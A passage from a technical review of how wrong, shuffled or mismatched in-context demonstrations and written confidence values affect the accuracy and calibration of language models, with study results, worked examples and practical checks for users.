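A drop of 0.51 in log likelihood means the geometric mean probability of the correct label fell by 40%. LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model, got worse on all nine tasks. The cases where performance did not get worse were mostly smaller models on tasks like RTE, where they were hardly better than guessing even with correct labels, so their performance had little room to fall.

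Accuracy alone can be misleading. Falcon-7B-Instruct, for example, lost only 3.6 points of accuracy on SST-2, in line with the earlier study, but its predictions became clearly less certain.

Kossen and colleagues also tested LLaMA-2-70B on SST-2 with only some of the labels randomized. Log likelihood was already clearly worse with 20% of the labels randomized, which made about 10% of them wrong. Accuracy stayed fairly constant until 60% were randomized, or about 30% wrong. This roughly matches the ideal learner, except that the model began to lose accuracy well before half of the labels were wrong.

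They give four reasons why Min and colleagues reached a different conclusion:

1. The earlier study did not measure log likelihood or entropy, which react more to random labels than accuracy does.
2. It used 16 demonstrations, and the damage from random labels grows as more are added.
3. Only one of its models, GPT-3, had more than 20 billion parameters, and larger models react more.
4. On some of its tasks, the models may have been close to guessing, so that random labels could do little harm.

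The choice of measure cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell by 20 to 35 points for all three LLaMA-2 models on SST-2. The earlier study itself supports the point about near-chance performance. According to a footnote, several of the direct models were not significantly better than random guessing on many classification datasets.

The effect of the number of demonstrations is harder to judge. When Min and colleagues varied the number, random labels lowered performance by 0.8 to 1.6 points, except on classification with four demonstrations, where the loss was 4.4 points. But they tested this on only two models. One of them, MetaICL, was trained specifically for in-context learning and was the least sensitive to random labels of all the models in the study.

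The way the two groups drew their random labels doesn't explain the disagreement. Kossen and colleagues drew them in proportion to how common each label is, which Min and colleagues found makes random labels less harmful.

### Flipped labels and preferences from training

Flipped labels test whether a model will follow its demonstrations when they contradict what it learned in training. Kossen and colleagues changed the scoring for this experiment to count a prediction as correct if it matched the flipped label. The table gives the change from correct to flipped labels, averaged over 100 demonstration sets.

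| Model and task | Log likelihood | Accuracy (points) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B, SST-2 | −0.08 | −2 | +0.17 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, AG News | −0.90 | −51 | +1.00 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, SST-2 | −0.41 | −34 | +0.52 |
| Falcon-40B, SST-2 | −0.33 | −15 | +0.39 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct, SST-2 | −0.45 | −29 | +0.48 |

LLaMA-2-70B followed flipped labels on film reviews almost as accurately as correct ones, though with less certainty. If the model was 95% accurate with correct labels, it matched about 93% of the flipped ones, so only about 7% of its answers were right when scored against the true labels. Confidence on a two-label task is at least 0.5, so average confidence would exceed accuracy by at least 0.43.

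On most tasks, however, the models did not fully follow the flipped labels. Their predictions improved at first and then leveled off at higher entropy and lower log likelihood than with correct labels. Telling the models in the prompt that the labels were flipped helped initially but did not remove the gap. Kossen and colleagues conclude that demonstrations cannot overcome the effect of preferences from training.

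Two further tests support this explanation. When the labels were "A" and "B", the models learned either assignment about equally well, presumably because training had not favored either one. On the private-message task described earlier, flipping the labels made much less difference than on most other tasks.

The conclusion may not hold for every model, since the prompts could contain at most 140 demonstrations and newer models accept many more. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) provides some later support for the conclusion, reporting that in-context learning alone still performed poorly with flipped labels on a task about following directions, while fine-tuning did much better.

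Size and post-training also affect how readily a model follows flipped labels. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), large models became less accurate as the share of flipped labels rose, while small models often did not. This pattern was clearest in InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned family from OpenAI, and mostly absent in the base GPT-3 models. Kossen and colleagues dispute the stronger claim that small models ignore flipped labels. Models of every size followed them on one dataset in the 2023 paper, which separates subjective from objective sentences.

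*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that instruction tuning weakens a model's ability to follow flipped labels. The Falcon-40B results above agree, since the instruction-tuned version lost about twice as much accuracy as the base model. The symbol-tuning study also flips the test labels, so a model that follows its demonstrations perfectly can score 100%. In the study of larger models, the same behavior lowers the score. A reader who overlooks this difference could draw the opposite conclusion from one of the studies.

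The same number of wrong labels can also do more harm near the end of a prompt. Kossen and colleagues built prompts with equal numbers of correct and flipped labels, and changed only the order. Predictions leaned toward whichever label assignment came last.

### Where false labels take effect inside the model

Wrong labels could lower accuracy by confusing a model or by giving it a false pattern to copy. Copying is more worrying for calibration because a model can give a copied answer with high confidence. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) tested the effect of wrong labels on 11 open models and 14 text-classification datasets, with up to 40 demonstrations. Their main prompts had flipped labels, and others had random labels or labels that were half correct and half flipped. Their measure, "calibrated accuracy", is accuracy adjusted for a model's bias toward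 particular labels, so it doesn't show whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower with flipped labels than with correct ones. It was 15 points lower with random labels and 12 points lower when half the labels were correct. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J chose the wrong label that the prompt had assigned to the class about twice as often with 40 demonstrations as with none. So it was at least partly copying the demonstrations' labeling pattern, not just answering at random.

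A language model processes its input in a sequence of layers, and normally only the last one produces a prediction. Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final decoding step to an earlier layer, to see what the model would have answered at that point. In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and wrong demonstrations. The two accuracies then diverged abruptly, between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy kept rising with correct demonstrations and fell with wrong ones. The researchers call this decline "overthinking" because the model would have done better by stopping early.

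They then removed the late layers by setting their output to zero. In a separate test, they removed only the attention heads in those layers.

| Model | Flipped labels: full model | Late layers removed | Late attention heads removed | Correct labels: full model | Late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
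| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J's gain is clearly larger than chance variation. In that model, the late attention heads account for nearly all of the effect. Removing the feed-forward blocks from the same layers barely changed the result (38.0).

Part of the problem comes from attention heads that attend to earlier inputs of the same class as the test question and copy their labels. Removing just five of these heads from GPT-J reduced the gap between correct and flipped demonstrations by 38.9% on average, but by only 15.1% when half of the labels were correct. The five heads were selected on an artificial task about plants, sports and animals, so the same heads seem to copy labels across many tasks.

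The method is impractical for most users because it requires access to the model's internals. Even without its late layers, GPT-J was about 16 points less accurate with flipped labels than with correct ones. The study also did not measure how confident the model was, in its final output, in the copied answers.

### What is known about calibration itself

A search in late 2026 found no study that measured ECE or stated confidence when demonstrations had wrong labels, but the search did not cover P(True) or the Brier score. Calibration studies usually vary other features of the prompt. For example, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations and their repetition.

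Among recent studies of in-context learning, Chung and colleagues come closest to measuring how wrong labels affect calibration. They flipped a growing share of the demonstration labels and computed the rank correlation between that share and the entropy of the model's predictions, for five models on five datasets. All 25 correlations were positive, so predictions tended to be less certain when more labels were wrong. On AG News, the correlation was between 0.66 and 0.77 for every model. On multiple-choice questions about word meanings, it rose with model size, from 0.18 for LLaMA-2-7B to 0.39 for LLaMA-2-13B and 0.73 for LLaMA-2-70B. The correlations don't show how much entropy changed, and entropy doesn't take into account whether the answers were right.

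If scattered errors reduce confidence faster than accuracy, they push a model toward underconfidence, as measured against the true labels. Results from Kossen and colleagues suggest that this happens. For LLaMA-2-7B on AG News, random labels raised average entropy by 0.91, so average entropy with random labels was at least 0.91. With four possible labels, this means that average confidence was at most about 0.72. Accuracy fell by only 13.4 points, so if the model was more than 85% accurate with correct labels, its accuracy with random labels was still above its average confidence.

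This kind of underconfidence also appears when the wrong labels are in the training data instead of the prompt. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) trained a classifier on labels with deliberate errors and measured its calibration directly.

| Wrong training labels | Confidence minus accuracy (points) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none added | +6.6 | 7.0 |
| 10% | −4.6 | 6.4 |
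| 20% | −12.3 | 13.1 |
| 40% | −24.3 | 24.4 |

With 10% of the labels wrong, ECE was slightly better than with clean labels, but only because the classifier had gone from overconfident to underconfident. The study ran each noise level once. It also used the faulty labels to adjust the classifier's probabilities, which may account for part of the effect. Unlike demonstrations, training changes a model's weights, so these figures indicate the likely direction of the effect for in-context learning but not its size.

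Consistent errors probably have the opposite effect. A model that follows flipped labels gives wrong answers, and the LLaMA-2-70B results on film reviews suggest it can do so with only slightly less certainty than usual. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) found something similar when prompts contained misleading passages rather than wrongly labeled demonstrations. The passages led models to give wrong answers to questions they had previously answered correctly, and the models' uncertainty stayed low.

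There is no evidence, even indirect, of how wrong labels affect the confidence a model states. Log likelihood and entropy are both computed from token probabilities, so they don't measure stated confidence, and a model that writes "90%" after every answer might keep doing so whatever the demonstration labels are.

### Checks for a prompt whose labels are in doubt

The following checks are for someone who has a set of demonstrations and suspects that some labels are wrong.

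1. **Relabel the demonstrations.** With 16 or fewer, a person can check all of them in a few minutes. With hundreds, check a random sample. If 5 of 50 are wrong, the error rate is about 10%, with a standard error of about 4 points.
2. **Look for a pattern in the errors.** Count which labels replaced which. If most mistakes turn "neutral" into "negative", the model may copy that rule with high confidence. Errors scattered over all the labels are more likely to make it underconfident.
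3. **Use the model to find suspicious labels.** Remove one demonstration at a time and ask the model to label its input, using the remaining demonstrations and also using none. A given label with a very low probability deserves a second look. Don't delete it automatically, because the model also assigns low probabilities to correct labels on difficult examples.
4. **Shuffle the labels.** Run the same prompt with its labels randomly reassigned among the demonstrations. If log likelihood and mean confidence hardly change, the model is mostly ignoring the pairing of inputs and labels, and a few wrong labels will probably do little harm.
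5. **Score against labels that someone has checked.** Test labels from the same source as the demonstrations are likely to contain the same errors, which can make a badly calibrated prompt look good.

Suppose a model produces these results for a two-label task on a checked test set. The figures are invented, and for simplicity the model assigns the same confidence to every answer it gives with a particular prompt.

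| Prompt | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.90 | 0.72 | −0.42 |
| Corrected labels | 0.91 | 0.90 | −0.30 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.78 | 0.60 | −0.60 |

With the original labels, the model is underconfident by 18 points. A user who measured only accuracy would see no reason to correct the labels, because accuracy is almost the same either way. The results with shuffled labels confirm that this model uses the pairing of inputs and labels.

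If nobody can check the test labels but their error rate is known, a user can estimate the true accuracy. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) considers errors that replace a label with any of the others at random. Its description of when a prediction counts as correct leads to

$$\tilde{A} = (1-\varepsilon)A + \frac{\varepsilon}{K-1}(1-A),$$

where Ã is the accuracy measured against the faulty labels, A is the true accuracy, ε is the error rate and K is the number of labels. The first term covers right answers with correct test labels, and the second covers wrong answers that happen to match a wrong test label. With two labels, this gives

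$$A = \frac{\tilde{A} - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}.$$

For example, suppose answers with an average confidence of 0.90 have a measured accuracy of 0.82, and 10% of the test labels are wrong. The model appears overconfident by 8 points, but its true accuracy is (0.82 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.90, so these answers are well calibrated. A user can apply the formula to each bin before computing ECE. The formula fails if the model tends to make the same errors as the test labels, for instance because the same model wrote them.

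When correcting the labels would take too long, a shorter prompt with only checked demonstrations is worth testing. If doubtful demonstrations have to stay, placing them early should limit their influence because models give more weight to later ones, though nobody appears to have tested whether this improves calibration. Near-copies of likely test questions need the most careful checking. In an SST-2 experiment by Kossen and colleagues with 10 demonstrations, the models did not reliably repeat the label from a single copy of the test question, but with four copies they always did, even when the label was flipped. Checked labels matter even more if a user plans to correct the model's confidence with the demonstrations, because methods such as that of Dhar and colleagues treat the demonstration labels as true.

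## When demonstrations differ from the test questions

Demonstrations can have correct labels and still be a poor match for the test questions. A user who needs to sort hotel reviews may have labels only for film reviews, or may have picked clear-cut examples when most of the reviews to be sorted are borderline. A mismatch doesn't always hurt accuracy, because demonstrations help partly by showing the model the task and its possible labels. A mismatch hurts calibration if it lowers accuracy without lowering confidence.

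| What differs | Example | Likely effect on accuracy | Likely effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject or source | Film reviews as demonstrations, hotel reviews as test questions | Small if the task and format are the same | Still rises, because the prompt shows the labels and format |
| Share of each label | Half of the demonstrations are toxic comments, but only a tenth of the test comments are | Too many "toxic" answers | Too high for "toxic", too low for the other label |
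| Difficulty | Clear-cut demonstrations, borderline test questions | Hard to predict | May stay as high as on easy questions |
| Similarity to the particular question | Random demonstrations instead of the closest ones | Lower, especially with many labels | Less pull toward the label that the closest examples share |

Most of these expectations are inferences from how models recognize tasks and pick up label frequencies. A search in late 2026 found direct measurements of calibration error only for source and similarity.

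### Demonstrations from another source

Si and colleagues tested GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, first with demonstrations from the same dataset and then with ones from Natural Questions. They compared it with DPR-BERT, a much smaller system trained on Natural Questions that looks up relevant passages and extracts an answer from them.

| Model | Test questions | Source of demonstrations or training data | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Brier score |
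|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 73.8 | 3.8 | 0.159 |
| GPT-3 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | 73.0 | 1.6 | 0.152 |
| GPT-3 | HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 29.8 | 25.0 | 0.235 |
| GPT-3 | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | 27.7 | 24.1 | 0.252 |
| GPT-3 | Natural Questions | Natural Questions | 40.5 | 18.9 | 0.233 |
| DPR-BERT | Natural Questions | Natural Questions | 36.1 | 29.4 | 0.335 |
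| DPR-BERT | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | 33.1 | 33.1 | 0.352 |
| DPR-BERT | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | 23.6 | 45.7 | 0.424 |

GPT-3's ECE was slightly lower with mismatched demonstrations on both datasets. This is weak evidence that a mismatch improves calibration, because the differences are small and how much they vary across demonstration sets is unknown. On HotpotQA, the Brier score got worse. The lower accuracy cannot explain this, since it reduced the score's uncertainty term from 0.209 to 0.200. Either the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well, or it was much further off on some answers.

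The test questions affected calibration far more than the source of the demonstrations did. With demonstrations from Natural Questions, ECE was 1.6% on TriviaQA, 18.9% on Natural Questions and 24.1% on HotpotQA. So calibration error measured on the dataset that supplied the demonstrations is a poor predictor of the error on another dataset.

DPR-BERT's ECE rose on both of the new datasets. Si and colleagues conclude that a change of source is a problem for the calibration of supervised models, whereas GPT-3's calibration is similar whatever the source of its demonstrations. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DPR-BERT, because without a version trained on HotpotQA we can't tell how much of its error comes from harder questions. GPT-3 was also worse calibrated on HotpotQA than on Natural Questions, but its ECE rose by only 5.2 points, compared with 16.3 for DPR-BERT, so harder questions probably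 don't account for all of DPR-BERT's increase.

These results support only the claim that taking demonstrations from a different set of factual questions did little harm to one older model's calibration. All three datasets have English questions with short factual answers, so the task is much the same whichever dataset the demonstrations come from. The results don't cover demonstrations about film reviews followed by test questions about medical notes, or demonstrations from a task with different labels.

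Evidence on accuracy covers a wider range of mismatches. On six reading-comprehension datasets, Si and colleagues reported the same average F1 score, 77.2, whether the eight demonstrations came from the target dataset or from other datasets. F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer. (The individual scores for the mismatched demonstrations average 77.9, so one of the figures must be wrong.) With mismatched demonstrations, F1 was 3.6 points higher on RACE, a set of exam questions, and 1.7 points lower on a relation-extraction dataset.

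Adding more demonstrations can lower accuracy when they differ from the test questions. Si and colleagues gave GPT-3 demonstrations from QQP, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. They tested it on QQP and on PAWS, a harder version whose pairs share most of their words even when their meanings differ. Going from 4 to 16 demonstrations raised accuracy on QQP from 78.2% to 83.5% but lowered it on PAWS from 80.5% to 73.7%. The extra demonstrations may have taught the model to treat shared words as a sign of shared meaning. If so, it could well be confident in the resulting mistakes, but the experiment did not measure confidence on this task.

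Demonstrations do more damage when their inputs are unrelated to the task. Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with random sentences from an outside corpus but kept the label set and the format. Performance fell by 3 to 16 points in three of the four combinations of model and method. The exception was MetaICL with the direct method, which they attribute to the model's special training for in-context learning. GPT-J with the direct method did significantly worse on multiple choice with these demonstrations than with none. Min and colleagues suggest that relevant inputs help by making the prompt more like the text a model saw in training.

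The subject of the demonstrations also affected GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models. On multiple-choice news questions without demonstrations, GPT-3.5 answered 73% correctly and refused to answer 16%. Five demonstrations from the same news source cut refusals to 1% but left accuracy almost unchanged at 72%. With five demonstrations about machine learning, refusals stayed at 16% and accuracy fell to 64%. GPT-4's accuracy was 77% without demonstrations, 84% with the news demonstrations and 75% with the machine-learning ones.

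The GPT-3.5 result suggests that even well-matched demonstrations can make a model more willing to answer without making it more accurate. Refusals are a rough sign of low confidence, but neither this test nor the one by Min and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy, so they don't establish how a mismatch affects calibration.

### Different shares of each label

Demonstrations and test questions can come from the same source but contain the labels in different proportions, which statisticians call label shift. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) describes majority-label bias as a label shift inside the model that a few skewed demonstrations can cause.

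Balanced demonstrations can cause the same problem when the test labels are unbalanced. Suppose half of the demonstrations are toxic comments, but only 10% of the test comments are toxic. One test comment contains wording that is three times as common in toxic comments as in others. The correct probability that it is toxic is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 3}{0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 1} = 0.25.$$

A learner that takes the label shares from the demonstrations would replace both 0.1 and 0.9 with 0.5. It would then answer "toxic" with a confidence of 0.75 but be right only a quarter of the time. Balancing the labels is a sensible guard against majority-label bias, but it doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence.

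Real models seem less sensitive to label shares than this learner. *Beyond Performance* (2024) varied the label balance of eight demonstrations on 197 tasks with two labels. On most tasks, imbalance had little effect unless at most one of the eight demonstrations had the rarer label. The study measured performance and label bias rather than calibration error, so smaller effects on confidence are still possible.

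A pool that leaves out a whole type of question is riskier. Si and colleagues tested GPT-3 on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. Some BBQ questions contain the answer, while others lack the information needed to answer them, so the correct option is something like "Cannot be determined". With eight demonstrations that were all unanswerable, GPT-3 was right on 99.9% of the unanswerable questions but only 13.2% of the answerable ones. With a mixture of both types, it was right on 96.8% of the unanswerable questions and 76.0% of the answerable ones.

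### Difficulty and what the model can already answer

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern known as the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the effect may be a statistical artifact of the noisy relationship between confidence and accuracy. Either way, if a model's confidence falls less than its accuracy as questions get harder, a prompt that makes the model seem calibrated on easy questions will leave it overconfident on hard ones.

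*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) used easy questions to set a confidence threshold meant to keep errors below a chosen limit, then applied it to hard questions. When a separate model's scores defined which questions were hard, 23.3% of a Qwen model's answers above the threshold were wrong, well over the limit. The study varied the questions used to set the threshold, not the demonstrations, but the same problem arises when a user checks calibration on questions as easy as the demonstrations before asking harder ones.

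The difficulty of the demonstrations is a separate matter. In *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge*, Lee, Atreya and colleagues (2023) sorted examples by whether the model could already answer them, then compared sets of six demonstrations on grade-school math (GSM8K) and two language-inference tasks. The table gives Llama 2's accuracy in percent, averaged over four draws.

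| Task | All unknown | Random | Half known, half unknown | All known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 33.1 | 34.8 | 36.4 | 32.0 |
| RTE | 72.2 | 79.1 | 79.8 | 79.1 |
| SNLI | 62.7 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 68.6 |

The mixed sets scored highest on all three tasks, but they beat random sets by only 0.7 to 1.7 points. The clearest result is that unknown demonstrations hurt performance on the two language-inference tasks. Lee and colleagues used three datasets where each question has several correct answers. Demonstrations for which the model already knew about half of the answers gave the best exact-match scores for both Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, but by at most 0.4 points over the next-best set. All the demonstrations in this part of the study were moderately similar to the rest of the pool, so that differences in similarity would not distort the comparison.

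Lee and colleagues suggest that unknown demonstrations encourage a model to make up plausible answers, while mixed ones encourage it to use what it knows and make educated guesses. Labeling errors are another possible explanation for the language-inference results. Examples that a model gets wrong are more likely to have mistaken or debatable labels, so a set of unknown demonstrations may contain more wrong labels.

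The effect on confidence is unclear. If unknown demonstrations teach a model to answer whether or not it has the knowledge, they should make it overconfident. But the model also gives low probabilities to the correct answers in such a prompt, and an ideal learner would infer that it is bad at the task and become less confident. Known demonstrations would make this learner more confident, and could make it overconfident on harder test questions. A mix of known and unknown demonstrations, in roughly the proportions found in the test questions, seems safest, but that is an inference from how an ideal learner would behave.

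The search found no study that measured ECE while varying whether the model could already answer the demonstrations. *MedErrBench* (2026) comes closest. It tested three models on finding and correcting errors in Chinese medical texts, using easy, medium or hard demonstrations. The best difficulty level depended on the model: medium for Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro, easy for DeepSeek-V3 on correction, and hard for Gemini 2.0 Flash on most measures. Doubao had the highest confidence of the three models at every difficulty level, but this does not show whether harder demonstrations bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy.

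### Choosing demonstrations similar to each question

A program can pick the demonstrations closest to each test question instead of using the same ones throughout. Dhar and colleagues compared this method with random selection. They used an embedding model to turn every text into a vector of 768 numbers, then chose the training examples whose vectors were closest in direction to the test question's. The table gives average ECE before any correction.

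| Model | Random (%) | Similar (%) | Tasks where ECE rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 25.7 | 18.3 | Amazon Counterfactual |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 20.9 | 18.0 | Amazon Counterfactual |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.2 | 8.3 | CommonsenseQA, WildGuard |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.2 | 10.2 | Amazon Counterfactual |

The averages cover eight tasks for the three open models and four for Gemini. Similar demonstrations lowered average ECE for every model, but all four were still noticeably miscalibrated.

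Dhar and colleagues also report Phi-4-mini's accuracy on each task, which helps explain the improvement.

| Task | Number of labels | Accuracy, random → similar (%) | ECE, random → similar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massive Intent | 60 | 58.5 → 83.0 | 21.2 → 10.7 |
| MetaTool | 47 | 61.8 → 84.4 | 23.0 → 9.4 |
| WildGuard | 15 | 26.4 → 55.2 | 46.5 → 24.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 69.7 → 70.6 | 21.8 → 18.3 |
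| MedQA | 4 | 52.5 → 57.1 | 21.8 → 17.3 |
| When2Call | 3 | 52.6 → 53.3 | 36.4 → 33.1 |
| WikiToxic | 2 | 72.6 → 78.4 | 19.9 → 15.9 |
| Amazon Counterfactual | 2 | 78.0 → 76.6 | 15.3 → 17.1 |

The three tasks with the most labels account for about three-quarters of the total fall in ECE, and accuracy on them rose by 22 to 29 points. With 60 equally common labels, ten random demonstrations would include the correct label only about 15% of the time, but demonstrations similar to the test question are much more likely to include it. On the other five tasks, ECE fell by an average of only 2.7 points.

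With similar demonstrations instead of random ones, the model's accuracy rose by about 11 points and its average confidence by about 3, so the gap between them shrank even though confidence did not fall. The confidence estimates, about 84.7% with random demonstrations and 88.1% with similar ones, assume that nearly all of the model's calibration error was overconfidence.

The method can fail on Amazon Counterfactual, where the model has to decide whether a product review describes something that didn't happen, as in "I wish I had loved this one". The most similar reviews may be about the same kind of product but have a different label. For Gemma, ECE rose from 14.2% to 18.9%, and the Brier score, summed over both labels, worsened from 0.253 to 0.366. *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026) says more generally that similar wording or meaning may not reflect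 how useful a demonstration is for the prediction.

Demonstrations that are similar to the test question also make label bias harder to correct. If most of a question's closest neighbors have the same label, that is often real evidence that the label is correct. Dhar and colleagues warn that subtracting the prompt's apparent label bias can then reduce confidence in the correct answer.

The random and similar demonstrations came from the same training data, so the experiment does not test demonstrations whose subject differs from that of the test questions. For example, it does not show whether the most similar film reviews would improve calibration on hotel reviews.

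### Detecting a mismatch and choosing a pool

A user can look for a mismatch before labeling any test questions:

1. **Try to tell the two sources apart.** Mix 100 inputs from the demonstration pool with 100 test inputs and ask a colleague to sort them. About 50% correct means that the colleague sees no difference, while 90% means that the texts clearly differ. Length and layout count too.
2. **Compare the model's confidence.** Use one fixed prompt on unused examples from the pool and on test questions. If average confidence is 0.90 on the first and 0.75 on the second, the test questions are probably harder or unfamiliar. *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (2023) goes further and uses the distribution of a model's confidence to estimate its accuracy on a new dataset.
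3. **Compare perplexity,** a measure of how improbable the model finds a text. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) treats high perplexity as a sign that text differs from what the model saw in training. If it is much higher for the test questions than for the pool, the pool may be too easy or too conventional.

These checks can reveal a difference, but similar results don't rule one out. The user still needs some labeled test questions to measure calibration.

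Demonstrations are usually best drawn from the material the prompt will have to handle, including borderline cases and every common type of question. Coverage matters as well as similarity to the test question. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) observes that similar demonstrations often do little to influence the model's decision. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared a pool of demonstrations that identified the task with one that left it ambiguous, on the same test questions. Two Qwen models were more accurate with the pool that identified the task, and its advantage generally grew with the number of demonstrations. When the task is to classify film reviews, a negative review full of praise for the actors is useful because it shows that the label depends on the overall verdict.

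Checking how often examples in the pool have the same label as their nearest neighbors can help decide whether to choose demonstrations by similarity. Similarity is unlikely to help if the labels match little more often than chance, but it is worth trying if there are many labels and agreement is high.

A well-matched pool doesn't guarantee good calibration either. Zhang and colleagues report that taking demonstrations from the validation set did not by itself produce calibrated predictions. The candidate pools therefore need a direct comparison on the same labeled test questions, with several demonstration sets from each. Suppose a user has a large pool of film reviews and labels 190 hotel reviews, keeping 40 as a second pool and 150 for testing (the results are invented):

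| Demonstrations | Test questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Film reviews | 0.93 | 0.94 | +0.01 |
| Film reviews | Hotel reviews | 0.84 | 0.93 | +0.09 |
| Hotel reviews | Hotel reviews | 0.86 | 0.88 | +0.02 |

The film-review prompt looks well calibrated on film reviews but is overconfident by nine points on hotel reviews. With 150 test questions, the standard error of accuracy is about three points, so chance is unlikely to explain the overconfidence but could easily explain the hotel pool's two-point advantage in accuracy. The hotel pool is the better choice for a user who needs trustworthy confidence, even though it is smaller and hardly more accurate.

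## When demonstrations state how confident to be

A demonstration can contain more than an input and its answer. A user who wants stated confidence can write a number into each one:

```
Review: The jokes fall flat.
Sentiment: Negative
Confidence: 95%

Review: A warm and clever script.
Sentiment: Positive
Confidence: 95%

Review: Slow to start, but I loved the ending.
Sentiment:
```

When each demonstration states a confidence after its answer, the model will normally do the same. The usefulness of the model's number depends largely on the numbers in the prompt. If those are all the same, the model can learn from them what to write, but not which answers should get a lower confidence.

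### What a model can learn from a written confidence

The simplest thing a model can learn from these demonstrations is the format, here a percentage on the line after the answer. It can also learn the usual confidence level, for example that most answers get about 95%. If the percentages vary between demonstrations, the model may also learn which questions deserve less confidence, such as reviews that mix praise with complaint.

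Suppose every demonstration has a stated confidence of 95%, and the model copies that number for every answer but is right 60% of the time. Its ECE is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. Its AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, is 0.5 because every comparison is a tie and a tie counts as half. If the model always wrote 60% instead, its ECE would be 0, and a user would know how many answers to expect to be wrong. Its AUROC would still be 0.5, because the confidence wouldn't help the user tell which answers those were.

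To do better, the model has to tell questions apart. Say that half of the questions are easy, with an accuracy of 90%, and half are hard, with an accuracy of 30%:

| What the model writes | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% every time | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| 60% every time | 0.60 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 90% or 30%, at random | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
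| 90% on easy questions, 30% on hard ones | 0.60 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |

In the random case, a model that imitates the variation in the stated confidences does worse than one that always writes 60%. Varying these numbers just to make the prompt look realistic can therefore make the model do worse.

A varied set of demonstrations needs both high and low confidences, and these must correspond to something the model can detect in the question or the answer. It also needs several examples at each confidence level. If the set has only one short review at 95% and one long, mixed review at 60%, either length or mixed opinion could explain the difference.

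The confidence levels in the demonstrations should match how often the model being prompted gets such questions right. They shouldn't be based on the user's own certainty, because a user who writes demonstrations usually knows all the answers and could honestly put 100% on each, even on questions the model gets wrong more than half the time.

### GPT-3 and arithmetic

Lin and colleagues built demonstrations with stated confidences for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They used 21 types of arithmetic task, subdivided by number of digits and number format. Each demonstration contained GPT-3's own zero-shot answer, right or wrong, and gave the model's measured accuracy on that sort of question as the confidence. One of their prompts has confidences of 19%, 44%, 59%, 67% and 0%. The answer with 0% is wrong and the other four are right, including the one with 19%.

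The test answers were also GPT-3's zero-shot answers and stayed fixed, so the demonstrations could change only the confidence. This avoids the usual difficulty that demonstrations change accuracy and confidence together.

The demonstrations mainly covered addition and subtraction. The test questions either were about multiplication and division or had several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 100. For each test question, the researchers drew between 1 and 50 new demonstrations at random. GPT-3 was visibly miscalibrated with few demonstrations and began to improve at about 25. With 50, its calibration was close to that of a version fine-tuned on more than 2,500 examples.

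That fine-tuned model is a better standard for comparison on one group of questions than on the other. On questions with several correct answers, its mean squared error (the Brier score) was 0.220, compared with 0.341 for a constant confidence chosen on the training questions. On multiplication and division, its error was 0.155, compared with 0.153 for the constant. So 50 demonstrations probably taught GPT-3 something useful about the first group, but on the second they may have helped no more than a good constant would.

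The fine-tuned model was also underconfident on questions with several correct answers. GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on those tasks but 21% on the training tasks, and the model evidently kept some of the low confidence it learned in training. Demonstrations drawn from questions harder than the test questions could also cause underconfidence.

Lin and colleagues attribute the few-shot result to information GPT-3 already had about how likely its answers were to be correct. Fifty examples cover only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, so they think the demonstrations mostly helped the model recognize the task. But models often need only one or two demonstrations to recognize an ordinary classification task. GPT-3 needed about 25, which suggests that it also had to learn how to turn that information into percentages.

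Three details limit what a user can expect from the same method:

- **The confidence was not simply the number GPT-3 wrote.** The researchers averaged the five most probable tokens, weighted by their probabilities. They report that this differs more from the written number when there are few examples. It also requires token probabilities, which many providers no longer supply.
- **Each test question had new demonstrations.** With a fixed set, GPT-3 tended to mimic the most recent example, so a fixed prompt that ends with 95% may get 95% back.
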